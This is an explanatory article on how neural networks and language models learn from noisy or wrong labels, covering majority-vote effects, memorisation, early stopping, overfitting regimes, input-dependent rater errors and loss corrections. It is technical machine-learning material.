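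The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sources were not diverse enough. They write that a 1000-rated player "can be thought of as a noisy 1500 rated player", whereas a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. Players at that level presumably share gaps in their understanding, which a majority vote doesn't correct. As evidence, the researchers report that in positions occurring more than 100 times in a sample of the games, players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose.

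That evidence is fairly weak. Better players may choose more similar moves because they agree on the good ones, and most of the positions that recur often are openings or endgames. All three models also ended up near 1500, which could mean that networks of this size, playing without a board, can't get much further whoever they learn from. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

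A rating of 1500 is modest for such a model by current standards. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess transformer that played 200 games against the model trained on players rated up to 1500, winning 163, drawing 30 and losing 7. Its designers expected a large gap because the older model had learned only from weaker players.

### Language models trained on contradictory answers

Zhang and colleagues also found that several existing language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperature. But the researchers had no control over the errors in those models' training data, so the result is weak evidence about whether the errors had cancelled.

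In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated writers who each knew only some of the facts. When a writer didn't know a fact, the researchers gave that writer a random false belief instead, such as the wrong country. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these writers.

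With 100 writers who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it chose its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer. These results are consistent with a vote in which, on a typical fact, about 20 writers give the correct answer and the other 80 are split among many wrong ones.

The number of writers mattered even though the amount of text stayed the same. A writer with a false belief repeats it in every paragraph on the subject, so more paragraphs from the same few people add no independent votes. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, in which case a simple vote may fail. They note that the correct answer can still become the most common one if people write more about what they know. In a second simulation, each writer was right about as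 little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when the wrong answers agree with each other. He trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The largest models in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. (Neither group ever solved multi-step arithmetic, one of the four types of problem, which lowered both scores.)

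In both versions, half the solutions were wrong. The random errors could take about 12 different forms per problem on average, so each one was rare, while the false rule produced a single wrong answer that was as common as the correct one.

Krestnikov also checked whether the models favoured correct answers for any reason other than random errors being spread across many different wrong answers. He added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers to each problem. A model that merely matched the training data would then give the correct answer 50% of the total. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule, so they had a modest extra preference for correct answers over random errors but none over the false rule. Smaller models showed no such preference in this set-up, even against random errors, though it did appear at smaller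 sizes in another set-up.

Krestnikov also tested the case that Rolnick and colleagues left out, in which the false rule is more common than the correct one, and the models still learned the more common answer. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

Labels written by an AI system can contain both kinds of error. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to sort 9,000 curves into ten shapes, then trained another model on its answers. GPT-4o labeled 81.7% of the training curves correctly. The model trained on those labels classified 93.1% of new curves correctly, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o.

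Most of GPT-4o's scattered mistakes cancelled out, but it consistently mistook one group of cubic curves for S-shaped curves (sigmoids), and the new model learned to do the same. When Fujimura and colleagues made the errors random instead, with 80% of the labels correct, accuracy was 99.5%. Most of the new model's remaining mistakes therefore probably come from GPT-4o's consistent errors.

### Where correct labels remain necessary

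Rolnick and colleagues stress that, for the same number of labels, correct ones always gave better results than noisy ones. In a particularly clear example from Fujimura and colleagues, a model reached 81.8% accuracy with just 90 training curves, all labelled correctly. With 9,000 curves and random errors in 60% of the labels, it averaged 47.2%, and the results varied widely between runs. The larger set contained 3,600 correct labels, and the correct label was six times as common as any wrong one, so by the counting argument the model should have succeeded easily. Memorisation may have played a part, since the model went through the data up to 100 times.

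Researchers also need verified labels to measure how well a network has learned. A perfect digit classifier would score about 11% if tested against labels as noisy as the MNIST training set at α = 100. If the label errors are consistent, the test can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that called those cubic curves sigmoids would score higher against GPT-4o's labels than one that identified them correctly. For this reason, Rolnick and colleagues say that testing still requires labels checked by experts, and they limit their conclusions to noise not designed to mislead the network.

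## Why long training makes networks memorise wrong labels

The digit classifiers in the previous section learned the right answers even when 89% of their labels were wrong. Yet similar networks can also fit labels that contain no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on the relabelled images. The network, which has about 1.6 million parameters, fitted the random labels of all 50,000 training images. It scored 9.78% on new images, no better than guessing, whereas the same network scored 85.75% after training on the true labels.

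A larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor, and standard methods for discouraging memorisation did not prevent it. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

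A network has to see a wrong label repeatedly to memorise it. Zhang and colleagues point out that each random label stays the same in every epoch, and that the network begins to fit these labels only after several passes. In Rolnick's experiment, each digit came with 101 conflicting labels, so the network had no single label to memorise.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed that a network can learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The researchers also trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random starting points. On real data, the networks tended to get the same images right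 and the same images wrong. Images in random data differed much less in difficulty, which suggests that the easy images in real data are easy because they fit a common pattern.

### Why shared patterns come first

A small calculation explains this order. Suppose 100 photographs of aardwolves include 90 with the correct label and 10 labelled "striped hyena", and the network must choose only between these two labels. For each photograph, the score for "aardwolf" is the sum of two parameters. One, shared by all the photographs, represents the animal's usual appearance, and the other, specific to that photograph, represents its peculiarities, such as a bent grass stem in one corner. The probability of "aardwolf" is 1/(1 + e^−score), and every parameter starts at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5.

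At the first step, each label pushes with a strength of 0.5. The shared parameter receives a net push of 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40, while each photograph's own parameter receives 0.5, so the shared parameter moves 80 times as fast. Once the predicted probability of the correct label reaches about 0.9, each correct label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each wrong one with 0.9. The shared parameter then almost stops moving, because 90 × 0.1 cancels 10 × 0.9. But each wrong label still pushes its photograph's own parameter with a strength of 0.9 at every epoch, and no other photograph's label opposes that push.

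The table follows this model at a learning rate of 0.01, with one step per epoch.

| Epoch | "Aardwolf" on the 90 correctly labelled photographs | "Aardwolf" on the 10 mislabelled ones | "Aardwolf" on a new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 360 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

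At epoch 20 the network gives the right answer for all ten mislabelled photographs. It starts to repeat the wrong labels only after about 360 epochs. A single pass would move each photograph's own parameter by 0.005, far too little to matter.

Real networks don't divide their parameters this neatly, but their predictions can still show that they have memorised individual labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured how strongly the predictions of small networks trained on MNIST depended on the noise in the labels. This dependence grew on the training digits as the networks repeated more of the wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out digits with freshly drawn noisy labels.

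In one condition, Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a wrong one, and accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are always wrong still carry information about the correct digit, and the networks had learned not to choose that digit.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a deep image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. As the calculation predicts, the network first gave the true label for many of the mislabelled images and later memorised the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues also proved that this happens in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, when the data form two clusters and a share Δ of the labels is redrawn at random. The proof requires each cluster to have little spread in any one direction, and the number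 of input dimensions to be slightly below the number of examples (a ratio between 1 − Δ/2 and 1).

At the start, every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient. Most labels are correct, so the gradient points roughly in the direction that separates the clusters. As the classifier improves, the gap between prediction and label, p − y, shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for wrongly labelled ones. The wrong labels then dominate the gradient, and the classifier can use the many remaining dimensions to fit them all.

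When the shared rule is hard to find, networks can memorise wrong labels before they learn it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) both trained models on arithmetic with some wrong answers, but found opposite orders. In *Reason to Rote*, the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473. The model at first answered 5485, the correct sum, and by step 4,000 it was right on nearly all the items with wrong training answers, before it went on to memorise those answers. In the 2026 study, the models fitted all their training answers quickly, the wrong ones faster than the right ones, and accuracy on new problems improved only much later. Stopping early would have left those models with almost nothing but memorised answers. The calculation above assumes that a parameter for the shared pattern is available from the first step, but for some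 arithmetic tasks the network probably has to build one.

### Stopping before memorisation

For most image data, the simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Engineers usually hold back some examples and stop when accuracy on them peaks. The held-back labels can also be noisy if the noise is uniform, because accuracy measured against them rises and falls with true accuracy.

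Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this works under certain conditions. This is the early-stopping proof mentioned earlier, and it makes these assumptions:

- The inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same correct label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and any two classes differ by at least δ.
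- In every cluster, at most a share δ/8 of the labels is wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer with enough units. The required number depends on the clusters (between K² and K⁴, leaving aside how well separated they are) and not on the number of examples.
- Training uses the squared error and adjusts only the hidden layer's parameters.

After a certain number of steps, the network gives the correct label for every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. This number is at most of order K when the clusters are well separated. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. For ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9, so the limit is 1/36, or 2.8%.

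The wrong labels can be random or chosen by an adversary, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. But if images of aardwolves seen from the side form a separate cluster and most raters label them hyenas, that cluster exceeds the limit, even if the overall noise rate is low.

A companion result explains why memorisation takes longer. If two inputs are at most ε apart and their labels differ by at least δ, the parameters must move a distance of at least order δ/ε from their starting values to fit both. Fitting different labels to two nearly identical photographs therefore requires a large change in the parameters. Correct labels require a smaller change because they agree within each cluster, and moving the parameters in a few directions affects whole clusters at once. Li and colleagues looked for such directions in a CIFAR-10 network with 270,000 parameters, using 10,000 images from two classes.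 Only 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the strongest direction's effect on the outputs.

Their experiments go well beyond what the theorem covers. They trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST with half the labels randomised. When training was stopped early, the network gave the true label for nearly 100% of the training digits. After 200 epochs, it had fitted almost all the corrupted labels.

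Early stopping can still be necessary with loss functions designed for noisy labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with two such losses. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then stalled or fell under several kinds of noise.

### When a memorised label spreads to new inputs

In the table above, the "aardwolf" probability for new photographs rises from 0.88 to 0.96 as the model memorises ten wrong labels, because a memorised label stops influencing updates to the shared parameter. Memorisation does no harm in this model because each photograph has its own parameter, which affects only that photograph's prediction. In a real network, fitting one wrong label can also change the predictions for similar inputs.

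Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the noise a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. He trained five learning methods, none of them a neural network, on the same 4,096 examples, about 15% of which had wrong labels. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly. One method, which he built for the purpose, looks up the stored label for any input it has seen and takes a majority vote for the rest. Its error on new inputs was 0.1 percentage points above the lowest possible, compared with 0.5 points for a random forest and 13.1 for a full-depth decision tree. The methods had stored the same wrong labels, so a perfect fit to noisy data is a poor guide to accuracy on new inputs.

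Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort methods by what happens to their error as the number of noisy examples grows without limit. They derive conditions for each outcome in kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels using a measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how readily it fits each pattern in a series that runs roughly from smooth to jagged.

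| Overfitting | Error on new inputs | Eigenvalues of the kernel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches the lowest possible | shrink more slowly than i^−α for any α above 1 | Nikolaou's look-up method |
| Tempered | settles between the lowest possible and guessing | shrink as i^−α, with α above 1 | copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | no better than guessing (unlimited, for numerical predictions) | shrink faster than any such power | kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel |

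If the eigenvalues shrink slowly, the method can use jagged patterns to fit a wrong label with a narrow spike that affects almost no other input. If they shrink quickly, it has to fit the wrong label with smooth patterns, which distorts predictions far away. In the tempered case, the lasting excess error is (α − 1)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the commonly used Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d in d dimensions, so the excess is σ²/d, which is half the noise variance in two dimensions and 1% of it in a hundred. Adding a penalty on large coefficients makes any of these kernels benign, because the method then no longer fits every label.

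Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different shares of the labels flipped, until the networks fit every label. The overfitting was tempered, meaning that more data did not remove the damage. Each extra percentage point of flipped labels ended up adding about one point of error, as would happen if the network copied the label of the most similar training image. On other image data, networks whose training stopped early came close to benign overfitting, because their error approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels.

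*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks require many more input dimensions than training examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition, since each image has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies linear models whose inputs have a small group of dimensions that carry the signal and a large group that can absorb the noise. If the second group can't absorb enough of the noise, the noise ends up in the dimensions that carry the signal. *Deep lifts* (2026), which analyses deep networks that fit corrupted labels, also finds an error floor that rises with the share of corrupted labels.

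Early stopping therefore looks like the safer choice for ordinary image data. It's harder to say which regime very large models are in. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size and left open whether overfitting is benign on some realistic tasks.

### Where the damage sits inside a network

A network can memorise wrong labels without losing everything it has learned about images. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden layers of networks trained on clean and noisy versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked how near the same two images were in the other's. In very wide networks, moderate label noise hardly changed which images were near each other. The differences between the clean and noisy networks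 appeared in the step from the last hidden layer to the output scores.

If that holds more widely, someone with a small set of correct labels could repair a network trained on noisy labels by retraining only its last layer. It would also be consistent with Zhu and colleagues' success in training a single layer on top of features learned without the noisy labels.

Umar and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that the hidden layers of very wide networks come to resemble random features, meaning the features of a network with untrained hidden parameters. Such layers would be unaffected by noise because they learn little from any labels. Completely random labels did do damage, however, as a classifier built on the resulting features was less accurate than one built on random features.

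The damage is similarly concentrated in language models. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that wrong labels mainly distorted the layers that hold the most information about the task, and only slightly changed the order in which the models attended to different words.

### Noise that never repeats

Engineers sometimes add label noise on purpose by flipping a few labels at random at each training step. Because the flips change each time, the network cannot memorise them. Like redrawn labels, they also limit the network's confidence. With two classes and a 10% chance of a flip, the average update from an example falls to zero when the network gives the example's original label a probability of 0.9.

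*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* proves that randomly flipping some labels afresh at each training step can let a network generalise where ordinary training fails. The proof covers a two-layer network whose inputs each have one part that carries a weak signal and another that is pure noise. It requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. Ordinary training drives the training loss towards zero by memorising the noisy part, and the loss on new inputs never falls below 0.24. With fresh flips, the training loss stays high, but the error rate on new inputs falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fresh flips also improved accuracy, with larger gains for noisier images.

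In that theorem, the original labels are all correct, and the fresh flips keep the network from memorising irrelevant detail in the inputs. They would not keep it from learning the wrong label for the ten mislabelled aardwolves. At a flip rate of 10%, those photographs would still be labelled "hyena" at 90% of the steps, and a network that trained long enough would still learn that label.

### One pass in pretraining, several in fine-tuning

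Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of which appears in training only once. The model is unlikely to memorise an isolated error in that text, just as a network is unlikely to memorise a mislabelled photograph after a single epoch. It is more likely to memorise an error that many websites copy, because each copy counts as another repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that repetition reliably increases the amount of training text that people can extract from a model, and that larger models memorise after fewer repeats.

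Developers who run short of text repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating data up to about four times does little harm compared with using fresh data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested a far more extreme case, training a model on a fortieth of the data recommended for its size. Loss on new text was lowest at epoch 16, then rose until training ended at epoch 100. SmolLM2, a small language model, stopped improving when its developers repeated mathematical data about ten times, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). No fixed number of epochs is safe for every model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes times the size of the model, divided by the amount of unique data.

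Those experiments measured overfitting to ordinary text, not to wrong labels. Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments because developers train the pretrained model on far fewer examples and often repeat them several times. Li and Sen fine-tuned three older models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
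|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

If the models had reproduced the noise, as the fully trained image networks did, accuracy would be about 80%, 70% and 60% in the three noisy columns. Most of the results are well above that, so the correct majority of labels still strongly influenced what the models learned. The exception is Qwen2 with 40% of the labels flipped. The individual figures aren't very reliable, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none.

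Noise did less damage in translation. When Li and Sen replaced up to 40% of the French reference translations with unrelated sentences, Llama-2's score on a standard measure of translation quality fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. The counting argument predicts a contrast of this kind, because a flipped review label always supports the only possible wrong answer, while unrelated sentences almost never agree with one another.

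Repetition can also help when the examples are good. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over a small set of long worked solutions with a single pass over a larger set, using the same number of training steps. Repeating the small set could produce the better model. A developer who trains this way has more reason to check each solution, because many passes over a few hundred examples can also lead a network to memorise a wrong one.

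## Label errors that depend on the input

Early stopping works on scattered errors because a network usually learns shared patterns first, and those patterns are correct. If raters make the same mistake on every input of a certain kind, the mistake is also a shared pattern, so the network learns it early and early stopping doesn't help.

Suppose the wildlife project now sorts photographs into ten species, and every animal is identifiable. In one dataset, 40% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly across all photographs and all wrong species. The correct species gets 60% of the labels and each wrong one gets about 4.4%. In another dataset, 5% of the photographs show an aardwolf from the side, and raters label 90% of those "striped hyena". They label everything else correctly, so only 4.5% of all the labels are wrong. With enough data, a network trained on the first dataset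 can identify every animal, but one trained on the second gets every side-on aardwolf wrong.

The table adds a worse case, in which a bare majority of labels on most kinds of photograph agree on the same wrong species.

| Where the errors fall | Wrong labels | Labels that the best-fitting network matches | Its true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all photographs and all wrong species | 40% | 60% | 100% |
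| On 90% of the labels for one kind, which makes up 5% of photographs | 4.5% | 99.5% | 95% |
| On just over half the labels for kinds that make up 80% of photographs | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Two of these datasets have the same noise rate, and their best-fitting networks match the same share of labels, but one network is always right and the other is right only a fifth of the time. When the noise rate ρ is below one half, the fraction of inputs that a network learns incorrectly can be anywhere from zero to nearly 2ρ, because a wrong label needs to make up only slightly more than half of an input's labels for the network to learn it.

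The raters also have to agree on the wrong answer. If they mislabelled 90% of the side-on aardwolves but spread the errors evenly over nine other species, the correct label would tie with the other nine at 10% each.

More data makes the network learn the raters' shared error more reliably. Among 100 labels for aardwolves seen from the side, "hyena" outnumbers "aardwolf" by 80 on average, with a standard error of 6. Among 10,000, the lead is 8,000 with a standard error of 60, so it grows from 13 standard errors to 133. Smaller steps don't correct the error, because they reduce random movement around the average gradient, and here the average gradient points towards "hyena". Testing on labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the error either, since the mistaken network matches 99.5% of them and a perfect classifier would match only 95.5%.

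The network can only learn this error if it can recognise the kind of photograph that raters mislabel. Suppose there are as many face-on aardwolves as side-on ones, the side-on ones are all correctly labelled, and a cruder network can't tell the two views apart. It would learn from aardwolves as a single group, with 55% "aardwolf" labels and 45% "hyena" labels, and would classify all of them correctly. A more capable network would separate the views and reproduce the raters' mistake.

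Zhu and colleagues prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. Let ε be the share of inputs on which the noisy labels may be misleading or nearly uninformative. With m classes, no method that sees only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below about (m − 1)ε/m, however many labels it has. For ten classes and ε = 5%, that is 4.5%. Ignoring the noise guarantees an excess error of at most 5%, given enough data. The bound is half a point lower because a learner that knew which inputs had untrustworthy labels could guess at random on those and be right a tenth of the time.

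Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion for two classes in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. The best error any method can guarantee is proportional to the average noise rate, so learning reliably requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. This is also why a small, consistent set of corrupted examples can teach a model a behaviour even when the overall noise rate is tiny.

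### Human mistakes and artificial noise

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* provides the standard test of how much real human errors differ from artificial ones. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. A deliberately hard version of the dataset uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the noise rate to 40%. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong.

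Some of those errors are debatable. In several CIFAR-100 photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong.

To test whether the errors depended on more than the true class, the researchers divided the images of each class into five groups that a trained network represented similarly. If only the class mattered, workers would make the same mistakes at about the same rates in all five groups. The rates differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶).

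The researchers then generated artificial noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels, so each class had the same mistakes at the same rates, but on randomly chosen images. They trained the same network in the ordinary way on both sets of noisy labels. With clean labels, it reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Labels | Noise rate | Accuracy with artificial noise | Accuracy with human labels |
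|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever one exists | 40% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

At a noise rate of 9%, artificial errors reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, while human errors reduced it by more than five. Voting halved the noise rate but recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, probably because the errors that remain after a vote are the ones that workers share.

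On CIFAR-100 the gap nearly disappears. The reason isn't clear, but the matched artificial noise is already severe there, since it reproduces the classes whose most common label is wrong.

Most of the damage on CIFAR-10 seems to come from memorisation. The network assigned high confidence to wrong human labels more readily than to wrong artificial ones, which makes sense if workers mislabel images that resemble the wrong class. DivideMix, which trains two networks and largely disregards labels that seem wrong, reached 92.6% on the hardest set, within 0.3 points of its result on matched artificial noise. This score would be hard to explain if the workers' wrong labels had outnumbered the correct ones on many kinds of image.

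### Wrong images from the web

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in most of their experiments in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that label errors from web searches do less harm than random ones. They collected images by searching Google for class names and paid three to five people to check whether each image matched its label. From these images they built training sets at ten noise levels, from 0% to 80%, for 100 everyday classes (Mini-ImageNet) and 196 car models (Stanford Cars). For comparison, they made sets with uniform noise at the same levels. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over the ten levels.

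| Images | Training | Uniform noise | Web noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Stanford Cars | from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet | fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars | fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Errors in web labels depend on the input. A Honda Civic looks much like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front, so web searches mislabel one as the other mainly in side views. Why do these errors hurt less than uniform noise, when the workers' errors on CIFAR-10 hurt more than artificial ones?

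The findings differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform noise, whereas the CIFAR study used artificial noise that already confused similar classes. The errors also differ. Searches for "ladybug" returned flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. A network that learns to label flies as ladybugs loses no accuracy on a test without flies, and may even learn something useful about small insects. A worker who labels a truck "automobile" confuses two classes that both appear in the test, so a network that learns this error can lose accuracy.

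Web noise was nevertheless harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues' method, MentorMix, gives more weight to examples whose labels look clean and blends pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet at a noise rate of 50%, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points with uniform noise and by 2.4 with web noise. Early stopping was also less useful with web noise. With uniform noise, accuracy peaked and then fell sharply as the network memorised wrong labels, but with web noise it fell much less, and close to zero for cars. The researchers suggest that the network may not learn the correct pattern first when the errors are this realistic. They recommend starting from a network already trained on clean images, which raised accuracy under both kinds of noise.

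In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) made the source of confusion explicit by degrading images in known ways and having a pool of trained classifiers label them. Lower contrast hides a dog's fur and snout, so its silhouette could be a cat's, and speckle closes the open top of a handwritten 4, so it resembles a 9. DivideMix and another popular method, Co-Teaching, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when unreliable raters produced similar noise rates. DivideMix's good result on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on other input-dependent noise.

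### Three ways to correct the loss

Engineers can also change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. The main methods require different information about the noise.

A symmetric loss, whose values over all m labels add up to a constant C, requires the least. If a share η of labels is wrong and the errors are uniform, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* shows that

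average loss on noisy labels = Cη/(m − 1) + (1 − ηm/(m − 1)) × average loss on clean labels

For ten classes and 40% noise, the multiplier in front of the clean loss is 0.56. As long as the multiplier is positive, the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones, so training doesn't require knowing η. This still holds if the noise rate varies from one photograph to the next, for example if blurry ones have more errors, provided that the errors on each photograph are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the rate stays below (m − 1)/m everywhere, and some classifier could reach zero loss on clean labels.

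Side-on aardwolves break the requirement of even spread, and a symmetric loss then makes matters worse. With the mean absolute error, the average loss on these photographs is

0.1 × (1 − p_aardwolf) + 0.9 × (1 − p_hyena)

which is lowest when the network gives "hyena" a probability of 1. Cross-entropy would have stopped at 0.9. Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain that the mean absolute error gains its robustness by reducing the influence of examples that the network gets wrong, since their labels are more likely to be false. Once the network has learned to call these animals hyenas, the examples it "gets wrong" are the few with correct labels.

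Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct for class-dependent noise with two classes. Let a be the share of aardwolves labelled "hyena" and b the share of hyenas labelled "aardwolf", with a + b below 1. If ℓ_A and ℓ_H are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected losses are

for the label "aardwolf": [(1 − b)ℓ_A − aℓ_H] / (1 − a − b)

for the label "hyena": [(1 − a)ℓ_H − bℓ_A] / (1 − a − b)

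With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, these come to 1.5ℓ_A − 0.5ℓ_H and 1.17ℓ_H − 0.17ℓ_A. Seventy per cent of aardwolves get the first and thirty per cent get the second, so the average is ℓ_A, the loss a correct label would have given. The correction requires more data, because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies chance variation. It also requires the two error rates, though Natarajan and colleagues chose them in their experiments by trying several values and keeping those that worked best on held-back examples.

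They offer a simpler alternative of moving the threshold for choosing a class. In this example, a photograph that is equally likely to show either animal gets the label "aardwolf" 40% of the time, so the classifier should answer "aardwolf" whenever the noisy probability exceeds 0.4, not 0.5.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the idea to any number of classes with the noise transition matrix T, in which T_ji is the probability that an animal of class j receives label i. Their "backward" correction multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T, which generalises the formulas above. Their "forward" correction leaves the labels alone and adds the noise to the predictions:

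loss for label i = −ln(T_1i p_1 + T_2i p_2 + … + T_mi p_m)

The network's probabilities p then converge to the clean ones, because those match the noisy labels once T is applied. The forward version worked better in their experiments, partly because it avoids inverting the matrix.

T is usually unknown, but Patrini and colleagues show how to estimate it from a network trained on the noisy labels. If a photograph is certainly of an aardwolf, the class probabilities the network outputs for it are the aardwolf row of T. This method requires a "perfect example" of every class, a network that has learned the noisy probabilities accurately, and noise that depends only on the class.

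Human labels do not meet the last requirement, so forward correction helps only a little. On the version of CIFAR-10 with 40% human label noise, it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.8%.

If half of the aardwolves face the camera, the correct average labels for the class are 55% "aardwolf" and 45% "hyena". An engineer who picks a face-on photograph as the perfect example would conclude that raters never mislabel aardwolves, and would correct nothing. Even with the right average, forward correction would only raise the probability of "aardwolf" for a side-on animal from 0.10 to 0.18 (0.10/0.55), and the network would still predict "hyena".

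### Why the labels cannot reveal their own errors

An obvious fix is to use a different transition matrix for each kind of input. With ten classes, class-dependent noise takes 100 numbers to describe. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that for input-dependent noise, each of those numbers becomes a function of the whole input, which may have ten thousand to a million dimensions.

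The deeper problem is that different explanations can produce the same data. Suppose a group of similar photographs has 90% "hyena" labels and 10% "aardwolf" labels. The animals may be aardwolves that raters misidentify nine times in ten, or hyenas that they misidentify one time in ten. More labels from the same raters, however many, can't distinguish the two explanations, so the transition matrix is unidentifiable.

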